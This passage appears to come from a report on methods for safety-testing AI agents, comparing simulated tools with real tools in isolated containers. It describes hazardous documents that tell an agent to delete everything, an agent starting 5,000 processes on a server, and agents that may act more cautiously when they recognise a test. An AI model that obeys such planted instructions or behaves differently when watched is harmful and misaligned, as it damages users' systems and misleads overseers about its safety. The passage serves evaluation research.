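### Simulated tools in place of live ones

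X-AgentRed uses fictional services, so it can try combinations that would be unacceptable on real accounts. Claude Opus 4.8 writes the result of every tool call and tracks what has changed, so a file deleted by one tool is missing when another looks for it. A team could use the same approach to test the assistant with a hazardous document and apparently full permissions.

The results depend on how well the simulator imitates the real services. In a STAC test that Jung and colleagues ran in the same simulation, an agent started 5,000 processes on a small server, and the log recorded that the server ran out of memory. Claude Opus 4.8 simulated the server, so the memory failure was the model's prediction. A real system might have stopped the agent at a limit missing from the simulation. Wrongly refusing a command is a worse simulator error, because it hides what the agent would have done next.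 Jung and colleagues report no comparison with live services. Claude Opus 4.8 also generated the tests and was one of the four agents tested, so its blind spots could affect all three roles.

Running real tools on an isolated copy of a system avoids some of these problems. AgentHazard runs OpenClaw in sealed containers with real commands and files, and nothing carries over from one case to the next. This works well for testing actions like deleting files or changing settings, but less well for bank transfers or messages to customers, because a team usually can't replicate the bank or the customer.

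Even in a perfect simulator, an agent may not behave as it would in real use. If it recognises the test, it may be more careful than usual, which would make it look safer than it is, or less careful because nothing seems to be at stake. When Jaipersaud and Creager moved the same conflicts from a bare choice into a fictional story, the model's preferences shifted strongly towards refusal. This shows that the same decision can have a different outcome in a different setting, though it doesn't show that the model recognised a test.

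The team can check for such differences wherever both simulated and real tools are allowed. Nine valid tests of the assistant combine simulated tools with an ordinary document, and nine matching tests use read-write tools on the isolated copy. Simulated tools never remove a file, so the team should compare the commands the assistant issues rather than the files that remain. If the assistant issues delete commands only with the real tools, the simulated tests are missing the fault. If the commands match in all nine pairs, the simulation is probably adequate for ordinary documents. It may still be inadequate for hazardous ones, because an agent that behaves normally in a simulated office may become suspicious when a document tells it to delete everything.
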